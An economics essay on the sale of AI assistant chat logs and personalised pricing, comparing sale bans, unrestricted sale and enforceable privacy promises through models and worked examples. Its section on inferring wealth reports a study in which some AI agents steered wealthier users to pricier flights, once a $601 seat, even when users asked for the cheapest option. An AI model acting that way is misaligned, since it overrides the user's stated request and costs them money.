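Li (2026), in *How to Mismatch Consumers*, studies this kind of deliberate mismatch with two competing firms that each charge a uniform price. The platform shows some consumers only the product they like less. Suppose the price is about $67 and a consumer would pay $150 for brand B and $70 for brand A. The platform shows this consumer only brand A, and does the reverse for someone with the opposite tastes. Brand A then has a customer who would leave if its price rose by more than about $3, instead of one who would accept an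 $80 increase, so it has much less reason to raise its price. When values for the two products are independent and evenly spread, the best policy of this sort raises consumer surplus by about 41% compared with showing everyone everything, and raises the share of consumers who buy from about 83% to 88%.

The person with the $150 headphones in mind gains about $3 instead of $83. Li shows that the platform can choose at random whom to mismatch so that everybody expects to gain, but a user who later learned of the mismatch would probably still look for another assistant.

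An assistant that refuses to recommend overpriced products would be easier to explain. *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations* (Ichihashi and Smolin, 2025) derives the best such rule for a buyer who learns of a product only through the assistant. If the assistant knew the seller's cost, it could recommend the product only at a price equal to that cost, and the buyer would get the whole surplus. When it doesn't know the cost, the best rule is stricter about products the buyer values highly and more lenient about products the buyer values little. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $200. Under the paper's formula, the assistant should recommend headphones worth $160 to the buyer only if they are priced at $90 or less. It should recommend a pair worth $20 at any price up to $55, although the buyer loses money on that pair. Compared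 with an assistant that recommends whatever is worth its price, the rule doubles the buyer's average gain, from about $8 to about $17, and halves the seller's profit.

Ichihashi and Smolin show that this kind of assistant can adjust its rule so that the average price, the buyer's average gain and the seller's profit are the same whether or not the seller knows what the buyer would pay. Prices vary more when the seller knows, and within a natural class of cases the gains are spread more evenly among buyers. A sale ban would therefore protect users only from harms other than price, and might make the gains less equal. This holds only if buyers rely on the assistant completely. The consultant can look up headphones in another tab, and a shop that sells to many such people has less reason to fear the assistant's refusal.

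### Scoring the ban

A ban's effect on assistant users depends on who gets the logs and whether users expect the sale. With a single shop, a ban costs sophisticated users up to $50 each in the examples, while naive users gain between $0 and $31. With competing brands, a ban costs naive users $50 each on average if both brands would have bought the logs. If only one would have, the cost is about $25, because without the ban some buyers would have ended up with the brand they like less. Many brands make headphones, so the competitive case fits that market better, although a log that mostly reveals income would bring the result closer to the single-shop case.

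A ban can be less favorable for consumers as a whole than for assistant users. Under a ban, a shop that can't tell who came from an assistant has to charge everyone the same price. If well-matched assistant users push that price up, people who have never used an assistant pay it too.

A ban lowers total surplus, which counts firms as well as users, by $22 per customer in the two-headphone example if users are sophisticated and by $36 if they are naive. With three or more kinds of headphones and sophisticated users, a ban raises total surplus. With competing brands, it leaves total surplus almost unchanged, because nearly all of the money only moves between buyers and sellers.

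These figures leave out the risk of leaks and the risk from buyers who want the logs for something other than selling headphones. A ban removes much of the risk from those buyers, but it also encourages people to disclose more, which gives the assistant company a fuller record of each person that a hacker could still steal.

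## No limits, a ban, or enforceable promises: the comparison of 2026

The earlier models mostly compared a ban with free sale and counted only money. In an August 2026 paper, Dworczak and colleagues also count what people lose when someone uses their data. They add a third policy, under which companies may sell data unless they have promised not to, and the law enforces those promises. Their model is therefore closer to the sale of chat logs than the others are.

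### The players and the three regimes

A company sells one product, such as a year's subscription to an AI assistant. Each customer's willingness to pay, θ, is between 0 and 1, and only the customer knows it. In the examples below, 1 stands for $100.

A customer who buys leaves a record. The company can offer the record to a third party at a take-it-or-leave-it price, and a third party that buys it decides how intensively to use it. The intensity, a, runs from 0 to 1 and could stand for how heavily the third party advertises to the customer or how large a surcharge it adds. If the company sells the record, the customer ends up with

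θ − price − a × ℓ(θ),

where ℓ(θ) is the customer's privacy loss per unit of use. The third party gets 2θa − a², minus what it paid. It does best by setting a equal to the average θ of people with that kind of record, which makes the record worth a² to it. So if a record points to someone with a θ of 0.8, the third party uses it at intensity 0.8 and will pay up to $64. The company charges the whole $64, so the third party never gains or loses under any policy.

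Under "data anarchy", the company can't commit to keeping a record private, and since every record is worth something, it sells all of them. A "data ban" is a sale ban as defined earlier. In a "data market", the company can promise not to sell a particular customer's record, and the law enforces the promise. The company can then offer a private version of the product alongside a cheaper one that comes with permission to sell. The seller in Calzolari and Pavan's model can make such a commitment on its own, but here the company needs a law to make its promise binding.

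Today's assistants fall somewhere between no limits and enforceable promises. Regulators can sue over broken privacy promises, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Toysmart, but many of the promises are too vague to enforce. Jazlan and colleagues compared the privacy policies of 20 chatbots with the data the chatbots sent to third parties. Eight policies described the recipients only by category or purpose. Chaton, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but left out Microsoft Clarity, which was receiving readable text from conversations. Private or temporary chat modes reduced what third parties received, but most of their notices didn't mention tracking.

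### The privacy beta

The authors write the privacy loss as a straight line,

ℓ(θ) = α + βθ.

The slope, β, is the privacy beta. If it is positive, the people who would pay most for the product also lose most when a third party uses their data. If it is negative, they lose least. How much people lose overall depends on α as well as β.

In the advertising example, the third party sells a second product at a fixed price r, which is less than 1. The product is worth 1 to a customer who needs it, which happens with probability θ, and nothing otherwise. Advertising at intensity a annoys every customer by αa, but with probability γa it makes a customer aware of the product. The loss per unit of advertising intensity is therefore α − γ(1 − r)θ. Keener customers are more likely to need the second product, so the advertising harms them less and the privacy beta is negative.

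The other example replaces the advertisements with a personal surcharge of *a*. The customer avoids the surcharge with probability 1 − γ by finding the second product at an ordinary shop. The loss per unit of use is γθ, and the privacy beta is positive because keener customers are more likely to need the product and pay the surcharge.

Income can also make the beta positive. A dollar means less to richer people, so they tend to pay more for everything, including privacy.

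### Compensation through the price

Suppose the company charges $50 and half its potential customers buy. It then starts selling their records, which the third party uses at intensity 0.5. To keep the customer who values the product at exactly $50, the company has to cut its price by as much as that customer loses from the use of their records.

If the loss is 0.4θ, a customer who values the product at $50 loses $10 and the price falls to $40. A customer who values it at $100 loses $20 but gets the same $10 off, so they are $10 worse off. If the loss is instead 1 − θ, the $50 customer loses $25 and the price falls to $25. The $100 customer loses nothing and still gets $25 off.

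This is the paper's data-compensation margin. The price cut has to compensate the least keen buyer, so it overcompensates everyone else if β is negative and undercompensates them if β is positive. As long as the same people buy, more use of data leaves every consumer at least as well off when β is negative and no better off when β is positive. This holds even though every consumer in the model dislikes having their data used.

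The sign of β also limits how detailed the records can be. The third party wants to make the most intensive use of the keenest customers' records. If those customers mind this least, the company can offer bigger discounts for more revealing records, and each record can show exactly what its owner would pay. If they mind it most, a big discount for intensive use attracts the least keen customers instead, so the records no longer identify the keenest ones. The company can then sell just one kind of record, which shows only that its owner chose the version that permits sale.

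### How many people the company serves

Selling records also changes which customers the company wants. If an extra customer's record fetches more than the discount needed to win them over, the company lowers its price further and serves more people. If it fetches less, a company that can't promise privacy gives up some customers it would have served under a ban. This effect is called the participation margin. When values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, its direction depends only on α. Selling data brings in more customers if α is below 0.5 and drives some away if α is above 0.5.

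The two margins together give the rankings in the table. "Small" means a β below 0.5 when values are evenly spread.

| | Negative β | Small positive β |
|---|---|---|
| Data market or ban? | The market is at least as good for everyone | Lower-value customers prefer the market, higher-value customers the ban |
| Data market or anarchy? | Lower-value customers prefer the market, higher-value customers anarchy | The market is at least as good for everyone |

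The company always prefers enforceable promises, because it can use them to copy either a ban or no limits. Among consumers, those who would pay least for the product benefit most consistently from enforceable promises.

### Two tests that need only prices

No regulator knows anybody's θ, so the authors offer two tests that use prices alone.

When β is positive, the market is at least as good as a ban for everyone if and only if its private version costs no more than the product would under a ban. Someone who buys the private version gets exactly what a customer gets under a ban, so only the price can make them worse off.

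When β is negative, the market is at least as good as anarchy for everyone if and only if its cheapest version costs no more than the cheapest version under anarchy. The keenest customers buy the cheapest version and give up all their privacy under both regimes, so again the price determines which regime is better for them.

The tests are hard to apply because a regulator can't observe two regimes in the same place at once. The World Economic Forum's *Data is now part of the deal in every online transaction* (2026) proposes that companies offer each transaction both with and without data use, so that people can see the "data discount", the difference between the two prices. That would be useful to shoppers, but the discount is the wrong measure for judging a ban because a company can widen it by raising the price of the private version. The first test is meant to detect such price increases.

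### Two worked examples

Both examples spread values evenly from $0 to $100 and apply the paper's formulas. Under a ban they look the same. The company charges $50, half the customers buy, and, averaged over everyone who might buy, consumer surplus is $12.50 and profit is $25. (Dividing by 100 gives the paper's own scale.)

In the first example, a customer's privacy loss is 1 − θ, so customers who value the product least lose the most privacy. Under anarchy, the company charges between $24.40 and $33.33, depending on how revealing a record the customer accepts. People who value the product below about $58 don't buy, because they would lose more privacy than the discount makes up for. Consumer surplus is $15.35 and profit is $38.49. In a data market, the company sells a private version for $50 to customers who value the product between $50 and $67. Customers who value it more give up their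 records and pay between $22.22 and $27.78. Consumer surplus rises to $16.82 and profit to $39.81.

The data market is therefore at least as good for everyone as either alternative. It passes the second test, since $22.22 is less than $24.40. But a legislator may not be able to set up a working market, and would then have to choose between a ban and anarchy. Customers with values between $50 and about $70 are better off with the ban, while those with higher values are better off under anarchy.

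The second example is the surcharge case with a 60% chance of finding the second product at an ordinary shop, and the privacy loss is 0.4θ. Anarchy and the data market have the same outcome here, because a company that can promise privacy still prefers to sell everyone's record. It cuts its price from $50 to $29.43, and 59% of customers buy instead of 50%. The third party pays $49.70 for each record, so the company earns more from the data than from the product. Its profit rises from $25 to $46.69.

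Consumer surplus stays at about $12.50, but it goes to different people. A customer who values the product at $100 loses $28.20 in privacy and saves $20.57 on the price, ending up $7.63 worse off. A customer who values it at $50 gained nothing under the ban and now gains $6.47. Customers who value the product at between $41 and about $73 gain, and those who value it more lose.

The market fails the first test here because a private version would have to cost at least $57.63 to keep even the keenest customer from choosing it. The market would pass if the privacy loss were below about 0.17θ. At a loss of 0.1θ, for example, the private version would cost $47.52 and everyone would gain from allowing sales.

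One sentence in the paper suggests that all consumers prefer a ban to anarchy whenever β is small and positive. The second example contradicts this, because about a third of customers do better under anarchy. The paper's proof covers only the case where a company free to promise privacy would sell no records.

### Which sign fits a chat log

Advertising is the best candidate for a negative beta. Someone who values an assistant for planning their many trips is a good prospect for luggage, and may be glad to hear of a suitcase at a fair price. Some evidence suggests that targeted advertising also helps buyers through the wider market. *Digital Advertising and Market Structure* finds that after Apple's App Tracking Transparency rules limited the user data that online advertisers could see, industries more exposed to the change ended up with fewer establishments and higher product prices. But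 this evidence concerns the average buyer, and the privacy beta depends on whether keen users of the assistant gain more from advertising than reluctant ones.

With personalised pricing, by contrast, beta is probably positive. A shop that learns that the consultant pays for the best version of an assistant and flies most weeks has good reason to charge them more for headphones. Competition between shops can reverse the harm, though, as the example with two brands showed.

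For credit and insurance, the paper suggests a negative beta, because poorer people tend to pay less for products and have more to lose from worse loan or insurance terms. This seems right for credit but is less convincing for health insurance, because an assistant, unlike most products, may be most valuable to people when they are ill. Someone with a chronic condition who consults it every day would pay a lot to keep it and would also suffer most if an insurer read the log.

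Heavy use also pushes the beta up because people who rely on an assistant tend to tell it more. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, analysed 100,342 conversations that people had shared by link from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Long conversations were about 2.5 times as likely as short ones to contain risky private information. The study measured length rather than willingness to pay, though the two are probably correlated, and people who share chats by link aren't typical users.

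A company can sell the same log for all of these uses, and the losses then add up. The paper's main results hold for both linear and nonlinear loss functions, provided the loss only rises or only falls with willingness to pay. A log sold to both lenders and shops might break that condition, because poor users could lose to the lenders and rich users to the shops. The paper does not rank the regimes in that case.

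This is an argument for regulating uses separately, as Utah partly does for mental health chatbots. A law could ban sales to insurers and lenders but let users agree to sales to advertisers. Dworczak and colleagues assume that the company can't control what the third party does with a record, but they acknowledge that contracts limiting its purpose are common. Such a contract would need policing, because an advertiser that also sells insurance could use the log for both businesses.

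The model is also difficult to apply to chat logs because its records contain only what customers reveal by choosing a version of the product, which is very little when beta is positive. Chat logs contain much more. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), only 1.5% of messages stated the user's age and 0.3% their gender, but 34.5% contained some personal information, mostly revealed by context.

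The second example changes if the log shows exactly what each customer would pay, regardless of how they behave. If the company still charges everyone the same price, its best price is $31.29 and consumer surplus is $10.78. That is less than the $12.50 under a ban, even though customers know the logs are sold and 63% of them buy.

### Consent-or-pay menus

A data market for assistants would probably look like the consent-or-pay menus that some websites already use, where people either accept data use or pay for a version without it. Heidhues, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *Europeans should be allowed to trade personal data*, argue for regulated menus of this kind. They think European policy is stuck between letting platforms take what they like and making data sharing so difficult that it is effectively banned. A companion article from Bruegel, the think tank that published the paper,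 describes their proposed rules. Regulators would ban trade in data that is too sensitive to sell and forbid interfaces that steer people towards sharing. Large platforms would have to offer a choice of privacy levels, with matching fees or benefits.

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, disagrees on principle, holding that "personal data cannot be considered as a tradeable commodity". Others worry about fairness. Dworczak and colleagues quote a 2016 warning by Sandra Fulton of the campaign group Free Press that pay-for-privacy schemes could force a struggling family to choose between privacy and groceries. They reply that the discount may let the family afford the groceries. In their model, customers willing to pay less gain most from a menu, so poorer customers gain most if willingness to pay rises with income.

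The reply is reasonable, but it depends on an actual discount. Many people use assistants for free, and a company can't easily cut a price of zero (a later section takes up free assistants). It could add features to the free version instead, but a regulator would find those much harder to check than a price.

People would also have to understand the menu. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, randomly varied the cookie banners that people saw while browsing. When the banner didn't steer them, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Putting an option behind an extra click pushed many of them to the options that were easier to reach. Many closed the banner without choosing, and a survey found that people were confused about what closing it did.

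The estimates favour clear cookie banners that treat silence as acceptance over other designs that ask at every site. Letting people choose once, in the browser, brought a much larger gain because it spared them repeated decisions. For assistants, this suggests a single setting that applies to every company's product. But agreeing to sell a year of conversations is a much bigger decision than accepting a cookie, and silence would be a poor basis for assuming consent to it.

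*Competitive Markets for Personal Data* (Galperti and Perego, 2022) models platforms that acquire consumers' data and use it to connect them with sellers. In this model, giving consumers control of their data can produce lower total welfare than taking it without asking, even when they choose carefully. The data market in the 2026 paper, which Perego co-wrote, does better partly because a single company designs the whole menu.

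### Users who ignore the loss

Everyone in the 2026 model knows what the company will do with their data and weighs it before buying. Bisceglia, Bonatti and Scott Morton (2025) drop this assumption in *Regulating Privacy Policies on Digital Platforms*. In their model, a monopoly platform offers a menu of prices and levels of data collection to both sophisticated and naive users. Without regulation, the platform exploits the naive users. A default that protects privacy can create a market in which the platform has to pay for data. A hard cap on collection protects naive users but may block mutually beneficial trades.

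A sale ban resembles the hard cap. We can see how much a ban matters by adding naive customers to the two worked examples. This goes beyond the calculations of Dworczak and colleagues but uses their payoffs. Suppose customers buy whenever the product is worth its price to them, and their chat logs show exactly what they would pay. The company then charges $41.42 and sells every log, whatever the customers' privacy losses turn out to be. It charges less than $50 because it wants more logs, and the discount makes up for only part of the loss.

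The table adds a third example, in which use at full intensity costs every customer $100 (α is 1 and β is 0). It could represent conversations that nearly everyone would hate to see sold. Each cell gives consumer surplus, with profit in brackets, both averaged over all potential customers.

| Privacy loss per unit of use | Ban | Anarchy | Data market | Anarchy, naive customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
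| 1 − θ | $12.50 ($25.00) | $15.35 ($38.49) | $16.82 ($39.81) | $6.70 ($55.23) |
| 0.4θ | $12.50 ($25.00) | $12.50 ($46.69) | $12.50 ($46.69) | $4.77 ($55.23) |
| 1 for everyone | $12.50 ($25.00) | $7.29 ($18.17) | $12.50 ($25.00) | −$24.26 ($55.23) |

In the third example with alert customers, the company does better under a ban, as Taylor's mask shop does. Without one, it has to compensate its customers with discounts that total more than the logs are worth, and it would even have to pay most of them to use the product. Enforceable promises would prevent this, so a data market with such promises gives the same result as a ban.

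With naive customers, a data market wouldn't help. They see no reason to pay extra for privacy, so the company can choose not to offer the private version or price it too high for them to buy. A ban raises their surplus in all three rows, including the first, where alert customers would lose from it.

Real users are a mixture of both kinds, and some change from one to the other during a conversation. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that in longer conversations 60% of private disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation, which may mean that people become less careful as they go on. Research reviewed in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that even people who thought of themselves as privacy-conscious often gave away sensitive information indirectly. Such people may weigh the sale of their chat logs sensibly when they sign up and still tell the assistant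 more than they meant to.

### When the log is about someone else

The consultant's log might also mention a partner's illness, a colleague's salary and a child's school. None of these people chose a version of the product. A promise to the consultant also doesn't cover what a friend tells an assistant about the consultant.

Chat logs can also reveal information about people they don't name, such as the consultants who have never used an assistant, because those people share traits with users. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys users' data with money or free services to predict what each user is like.

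Suppose two users value their privacy equally and their traits have a correlation of 0.9. If only one sells their data, the platform has to pay that user half of what full secrecy is worth to them, because the data is noisy and reveals about half of what there is to know. If both sell, each gets only about 22%, because the other's data already reveals much of the same information, so buying from both costs the platform less in total than buying from one.

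By the paper's formulas, both users sell even if they value their privacy at up to 2.8 times what the information is worth to the platform. Each does worse than if nobody could sell, but neither can do better by refusing alone.

In the model, closing the market raises total surplus if people who value privacy highly lose more from what others reveal about them than everyone else's data is worth. In one example, there are two groups of ten people. Members of one group value their privacy at 0.9 times the platform's gain from their data, and members of the other value theirs at three times the gain. A correlation of about 0.11 between the groups is then enough to make closing the market better. At that correlation, one person's traits would explain only about 1% of the variation in another's.

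Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. The paper suggests instead that an intermediary remove whatever helps predict other people from each person's data and pass on the rest. That might be practical for a column of numbers but seems very hard for conversations, where facts about the user and facts about others appear in the same sentences.

VoxEU's *Can we have too much data*, a summary by the same authors, describes how Cambridge Analytica inferred detailed information about more than 50 million people from the data of about 270,000 Facebook users who installed a personality-test app. The article also argues that people may accept very little for their data because their friends have already given most of it away, and not because they care little about privacy, as many economists conclude. So if people agreed to the sale of their chat logs for very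 little, that would be weak evidence that they don't mind.

Other people's data can also help. Bergemann and colleagues describe a case where everyone's impression of a product contains the same error, perhaps because they all read the same misleading review. Comparing many people's data removes the error, so each person learns what the product is worth to them, while the seller learns nothing about an individual from the others' data alone. An assistant company could provide this benefit by comparing its own users' chats, without selling them.

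### What the log is worth, and the scores

In this model, all the gains from selling come from the third party's payment. In the second example, the third party pays $49.70 a record, far more than the winning bidder's offer of about $1.70 per adult account for Character.AI, even allowing for the distressed sale.

The result depends heavily on how much a record brings in. Suppose the third party uses the data just as intensively but the record brings in almost nothing, as when the buyer profits little from a surcharge or loan rejection that costs the customer a lot. In the first example, consumer surplus under anarchy falls from $15.35 to $7.74 and profit from $38.49 to $13.81. In the second, consumer surplus falls from $12.50 to $10.13 and profit from $46.69 to $17.59. All four figures are lower than under a ban, where consumer surplus is $12.50 and profit is $25. The company would be better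 off without the power to sell, because it has to discount its product to compensate customers for losses that earn it almost nothing.

At the paper's own parameter values, a ban leaves alert assistant users up to about $3 each worse off than under anarchy (no limits) when the privacy loss is moderate, and about $5 better off when it is severe. Naive users gain $6 to $8 in the moderate cases and about $37 in the severe one. If the company's profit is included, a ban lowers the total by $16 to $24 per potential customer in the moderate cases and raises it by $7 to $12 in the severe one. All these figures shift in the ban's favour if a log earns little.

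The score for all consumers is higher than for assistant users because it includes the partner, the colleague and strangers who resemble the people in the logs. These other people get no discount when the company sells the logs, and under a ban they could lose only advertisements they would have found useful. A working data market could match or beat a ban for alert customers with a negative beta, but it would do little for these other people because they can't accept or refuse the sale.

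## What a conversation reveals about willingness to pay

A chat log is worth more to a shop, and its sale can cost the user more, if the shop can work out from it what the user would pay. Taylor's customer list recorded only whether each person had bought a mask, while some of the later examples assumed that a log reveals the exact amount a user would pay. Alavi and Nozari have tested how closely a reader of a conversation can estimate that amount for headphones.

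### An agent goes shopping

The experiment used copies of one AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in three roles. One copy shopped for wireless headphones on behalf of a consumer. Another played a sales assistant with five pairs in stock, at prices from about $50 to $400. A third copy read the finished dialogue and estimated the most the consumer would pay. It did not see the shop's price list, but the sales assistant nearly always quoted prices in the dialogue.

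In half of the 720 dialogues, the shopping agent got a description of the consumer but no budget. The researchers wrote six descriptions and privately assigned each a budget, from $50 for a graduate student to $200 for a consultant who takes long flights and $500 for a serious audiophile. In the other half, the agent got one of the six budgets and no description, with strict instructions to keep the budget secret. The researchers ran each of the 12 versions 60 times, with up to four exchanges per dialogue.

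| Assigned limit | Average estimate, agent had a description | Same dialogues, personal details removed | Same dialogues, prices removed | Average estimate, agent had only a secret figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $161 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $211 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $310 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $440 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $775 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $1,390 | $222 |
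| Average error | $48 | $50 | $331 | $92 |
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.93 | 2.90 | 0.21 |

The slope is how much the estimate changes when the assigned limit changes by a dollar. The estimate changed by a full dollar when the agent was given a description, and by 21 cents when it was given only a secret figure. An agent that knew only the figure asked much the same questions whatever the figure was, so its limit was hard to infer from its dialogues.

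To find out where the information came from, Alavi and Nozari had another copy of the model edit the dialogues. It removed jobs, lifestyles, possessions, ages and remarks about money, but kept the questions about features, the reactions to prices and the final decisions. The slope fell only slightly, to 0.93. They conclude that the way an agent shops reveals the consumer's willingness to pay. The student's agent questioned whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asked about driver impedance and didn't object to a $400 price.

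That is probably most of the explanation, but the editing left in some remarks about money, and some edited dialogues still opened with a request for something "reasonably priced". A separate test removed the financial vocabulary from the descriptions before any shopping began. The slope fell to 0.85, and the estimate for the student rose to $142.

### How far to trust the estimates

No real consumer took part. The researchers assigned the limits to characters they had invented, so a slope of 1.00 shows that the model's estimates track their idea of what a consultant or an audiophile would spend, though a real consultant may be thrifty. When the researchers wrote three different characters with the same $300 limit, the average estimates were $290, $386 and $480. The same model also played every part, which may have made the dialogues easier for it to interpret. Alavi and Nozari argue from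 theory that other models would behave alike, but they did not test any.

A stored log also differs from a dialogue with a shop. It is longer, is in the user's own words, and may cover rent, illness and work. But it will seldom include the user's reaction to a price, such as $250 for headphones, and the model needed such reactions to estimate the right amounts. The column with prices removed is therefore the better guide to what a model could infer from a log. In that column, the model still put the six characters in the right order but got the amounts badly wrong.

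A shop could use its sales records to correct the estimates, because it sees who buys at which price. Suppose it has one customer of each of the six kinds, and a pair costs nothing to supply. The most it can make with a single price is $600, by charging $150, $200 or $300. If it charged each customer the average estimate from the unedited dialogues, it would sell nothing, because all six averages are above the assigned limits. After seeing this, it could charge three-quarters of the estimate. Everyone except the student would then buy, and the shop would take in about $1,060. The buyers would pay a total of about $190 less than their limits, compared with $200 to $550 less under a single price. Individual estimates vary around the averages, so a real shop would earn somewhat less.

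### Wealth from an inbox

Other recent work finds that models respond to users' wealth without being prompted to. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models access to the emails and profiles of invented users, then had them choose from 200 flights, 200 health insurance plans or 200 PhD programmes. The requests were worded identically for rich and poor users, but eight models recommended more expensive options to the richer ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 on a flight from Denver to Chicago and $284 a month on insurance.

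On average across models, agents chose flights for rich users that were $85 more expensive than those they chose when they knew nothing about the user, and flights for poor users that were $51 cheaper. Richer travellers may prefer more expensive flights, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the gap alone doesn't show harm. But some agents showed the same pattern even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. In one trial, an agent read three emails about the user's finances and recommended a $601 business-class seat, although a $91 ticket was available.

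Hiding financial information nearly closed the gap on flights. But hiding employment information widened GPT-5.5's gap on insurance by 40%, because the model then put more weight on the financial details that remained. A rule that bans specific fields could fail in the same way if it left out the important one.

The two experiments show that the inference is technically easy, but neither checked a model's guess against what a real person went on to pay or studied a shop that sets prices from chat logs. Priyanshu and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission has already documented firms using other personal and behavioral data to charge people different prices.

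A sale ban would not prevent either kind of leak. In the inbox study, the user's own agent does the steering, which is first-party use. In the headphone study, the shop learns the consumer's limit from talking to the agent, and nobody sells anything. A shop that runs its own chatbot could read its customers' dialogues in the same way, even if assistant companies were banned from selling theirs. Alavi and Nozari suggest three defences, including an intermediary that turns a rich description into a generic request before the shop sees it. All three make shopping less personal, as happens when users choose to reveal less.

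### What exact information does to surplus

If a log did reveal the most each person would pay, the effect on prices would depend on how much of that information the shop got. Suppose a product costs nothing to supply, and three buyers would pay up to $1 for it, three up to $2 and three up to $3.

| What the shop has | Prices | Buyers keep | Shop earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | $2 for everyone | $3 | $12 | $15 |
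| Every buyer's limit | $1, $2 and $3 | $0 | $18 | $18 |
| Two lists made to help buyers | $1 on list A, $2 on list B | $6 | $12 | $18 |
| The same two lists | $3 on list A, $2 on list B | $1 | $12 | $13 |

The lists in the bottom two rows follow a method from Bergemann and colleagues. List A contains all three of the $1 buyers, who buy nothing when the shop charges everyone $2, plus three keener buyers, one who would pay $2 and two who would pay $3. List A brings in $6 whether the shop charges $1, $2 or $3, so the shop has no reason to charge more than $1. The other three buyers go on list B, where $2 is the best price. Moving more of the keener buyers to list A would give the shop a reason to raise its price there, and putting fewer on it would leave some of them paying $2.

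The benefits in the third row depend on the shop charging $1 on list A when charging $3 would earn it just as much. If it charged $3, buyers would keep $1 instead of $6. A careful compiler could leave a few keen buyers off the list to make $1 strictly better for the shop, which would slightly reduce what buyers keep. But the compiler would have to know the most each buyer would pay and deliberately withhold most of that information. An error-prone estimate from a chat log would not produce list A by accident.

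Buyers with the same limit also pay different prices under these lists. Two of the $3 buyers pay $1 and the third pays $2. Bergemann and colleagues point out that people would therefore still have a reason to hide their limits, even from an intermediary trying to help them.

Bergemann and colleagues published the general theorem that sorting can produce any split of the gains within the limits described earlier in 2015. The theorem still holds, although Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found counterexamples to a side claim that one list for each price is always enough to reproduce an outcome.

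A regulator is in a weaker position than the compiler because it usually can't tell how a piece of data relates to what people would pay. In *Robust Regulation of Firms' Access to Consumer Data*, Higueras (2024) asks which data a cautious regulator could let a monopolist have in that case. Higueras finds that consumers as a whole are sure to do at least as well as they would under a single price only if every group the data picks out contains more than a certain share of all consumers.

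In Higueras's example, 40% of consumers would pay 1, 50% would pay 2 and 10% would pay 3, and the minimum share for a group is 30%. Splitting them into a richer and a poorer half would be safe, but picking out the richest fifth would not, because that fifth might include everyone who would pay 3, and the shop would then charge the group 3. For the nine buyers above, the same method gives a minimum of five-sixths, so no division into groups is safe. A chat log can pick out individual consumers, so a regulator who followed Higueras would keep whole logs away from shops that set prices, but might let an assistant pass on something as coarse as an income bracket.

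Another possibility is to blur the data. Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination Under Privacy Constraints*, study a rule that sometimes replaces the true facts about a group of consumers with random ones. The rule raises the minimum that consumers can end up with, but it can lower the maximum because it also blurs lists made to help them. More blurring doesn't always raise the minimum further.

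### Good data and bad data

A shop that had read all of a person's messages would still be unsure what that person would pay. Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh (2025) include this uncertainty in their model in *Good Data and Bad Data*, where a seller can use data to learn a consumer's type, but people of the same type still differ in what they would pay. They study when more data always lowers surplus and when it always raises it, regardless of how much the seller already knows.

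Customer data can reduce even total surplus. Suppose a shop's possible customers for headphones are 300 students and 300 consultants. The most each would pay for a pair is spread evenly from $0 to $150 among the students and from $0 to $300 among the consultants. Supplying a pair costs nothing. If the shop can't tell the groups apart, it charges $100 and sells 100 pairs to students and 200 to consultants. If it learns which group each customer is in, it charges students $75 and consultants $150, and sells 150 pairs to each group. It still sells 300 pairs, but 50 now go to students who value them at $75 to $100 instead of consultants who value them at $100 to $150. Consumer surplus falls from $22,500 to $16,875, profit rises from $30,000 to $33,750, and total surplus falls by $1,875.

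The economist Arthur Pigou reached the same conclusion in 1920 for straight-line demand curves like these, by comparing full information with none. Farboodi and colleagues show that for such curves every improvement in the seller's information does harm, however small. The result holds only if the types are not too far apart. In this example, the consultants' top limit can be at most twice the students'. Beyond that, the best price for consultants would shut out every student, and data that brings the students back can do some good, as in the first headphone table.

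In the paper, the overall effect has three causes. Imperfect data puts some people of each type on the wrong list, so two similar students pay different prices. Price cuts also reach more of one type than the other, and the cuts may be larger or smaller than the rises. Depending on the shape of demand, these effects together can mean that data always helps consumers, always hurts them, or raises total surplus while lowering consumers' share.

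In many markets, data collection is neither always good nor always bad. To judge it, a regulator needs to know what the seller already knows, which is nearly impossible to monitor. Farboodi and colleagues describe a cautious regulator, who allows data collection only if it is sure to help, and a bolder one, who allows it unless it is sure to hurt. For headphones and chat logs, the cautious regulator would choose a ban.

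### Personalised prices in the field

The online job board ZipRecruiter, which charges employers a monthly fee, provides good evidence, although its customers are businesses. In 2015 it let the economists Dubé and Misra experiment with its prices. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022), they describe randomly showing each of 7,867 new customers, all small firms, one of ten prices between $19 and $399. Each firm had already answered questions about its location, the job it wanted to fill and the benefits it offered. The economists used the answers and the purchases to estimate how each kind of firm would respond to any price.

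ZipRecruiter had been charging $99, but its best single price was an estimated $327, which would earn it 55% more per potential customer. Personalised prices, ranging from $126 to $6,292, would add another 19%, taking revenue from $39.01 to $46.57 per potential customer. Consumer surplus would fall by 25% compared with the single price, from about $95 to $71 per potential customer, so customers would lose about three times what the company would gain.

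Yet 63% of the firms would have got a price below $327. The losses would have fallen on a minority willing to pay a great deal, typically firms with about 20 employees, compared with about 10 at the firms with lower prices. By Dubé and Misra's figures, personalised prices are preferable only to someone with more than a mild concern for equality. A geometric mean of the firms' surpluses, which gives extra weight to firms that gain little, is about 1% higher under personalised prices, but measures closer to the ordinary average are still higher under the single price. With the $499 cap the managers wanted, consumer surplus would fall by only 2% and revenue would still rise by 8%.

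A second experiment tested these estimates from the first on new customers. Each firm saw a price of $99, $249 or a personalised price of no more than $499. The company earned $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59 per potential customer respectively, close to the predictions. About 15% of firms bought at $249, and 15% at a personalised price. Personalised prices earned about 10% more than the $249 price, with an 87% chance that the advantage was real.

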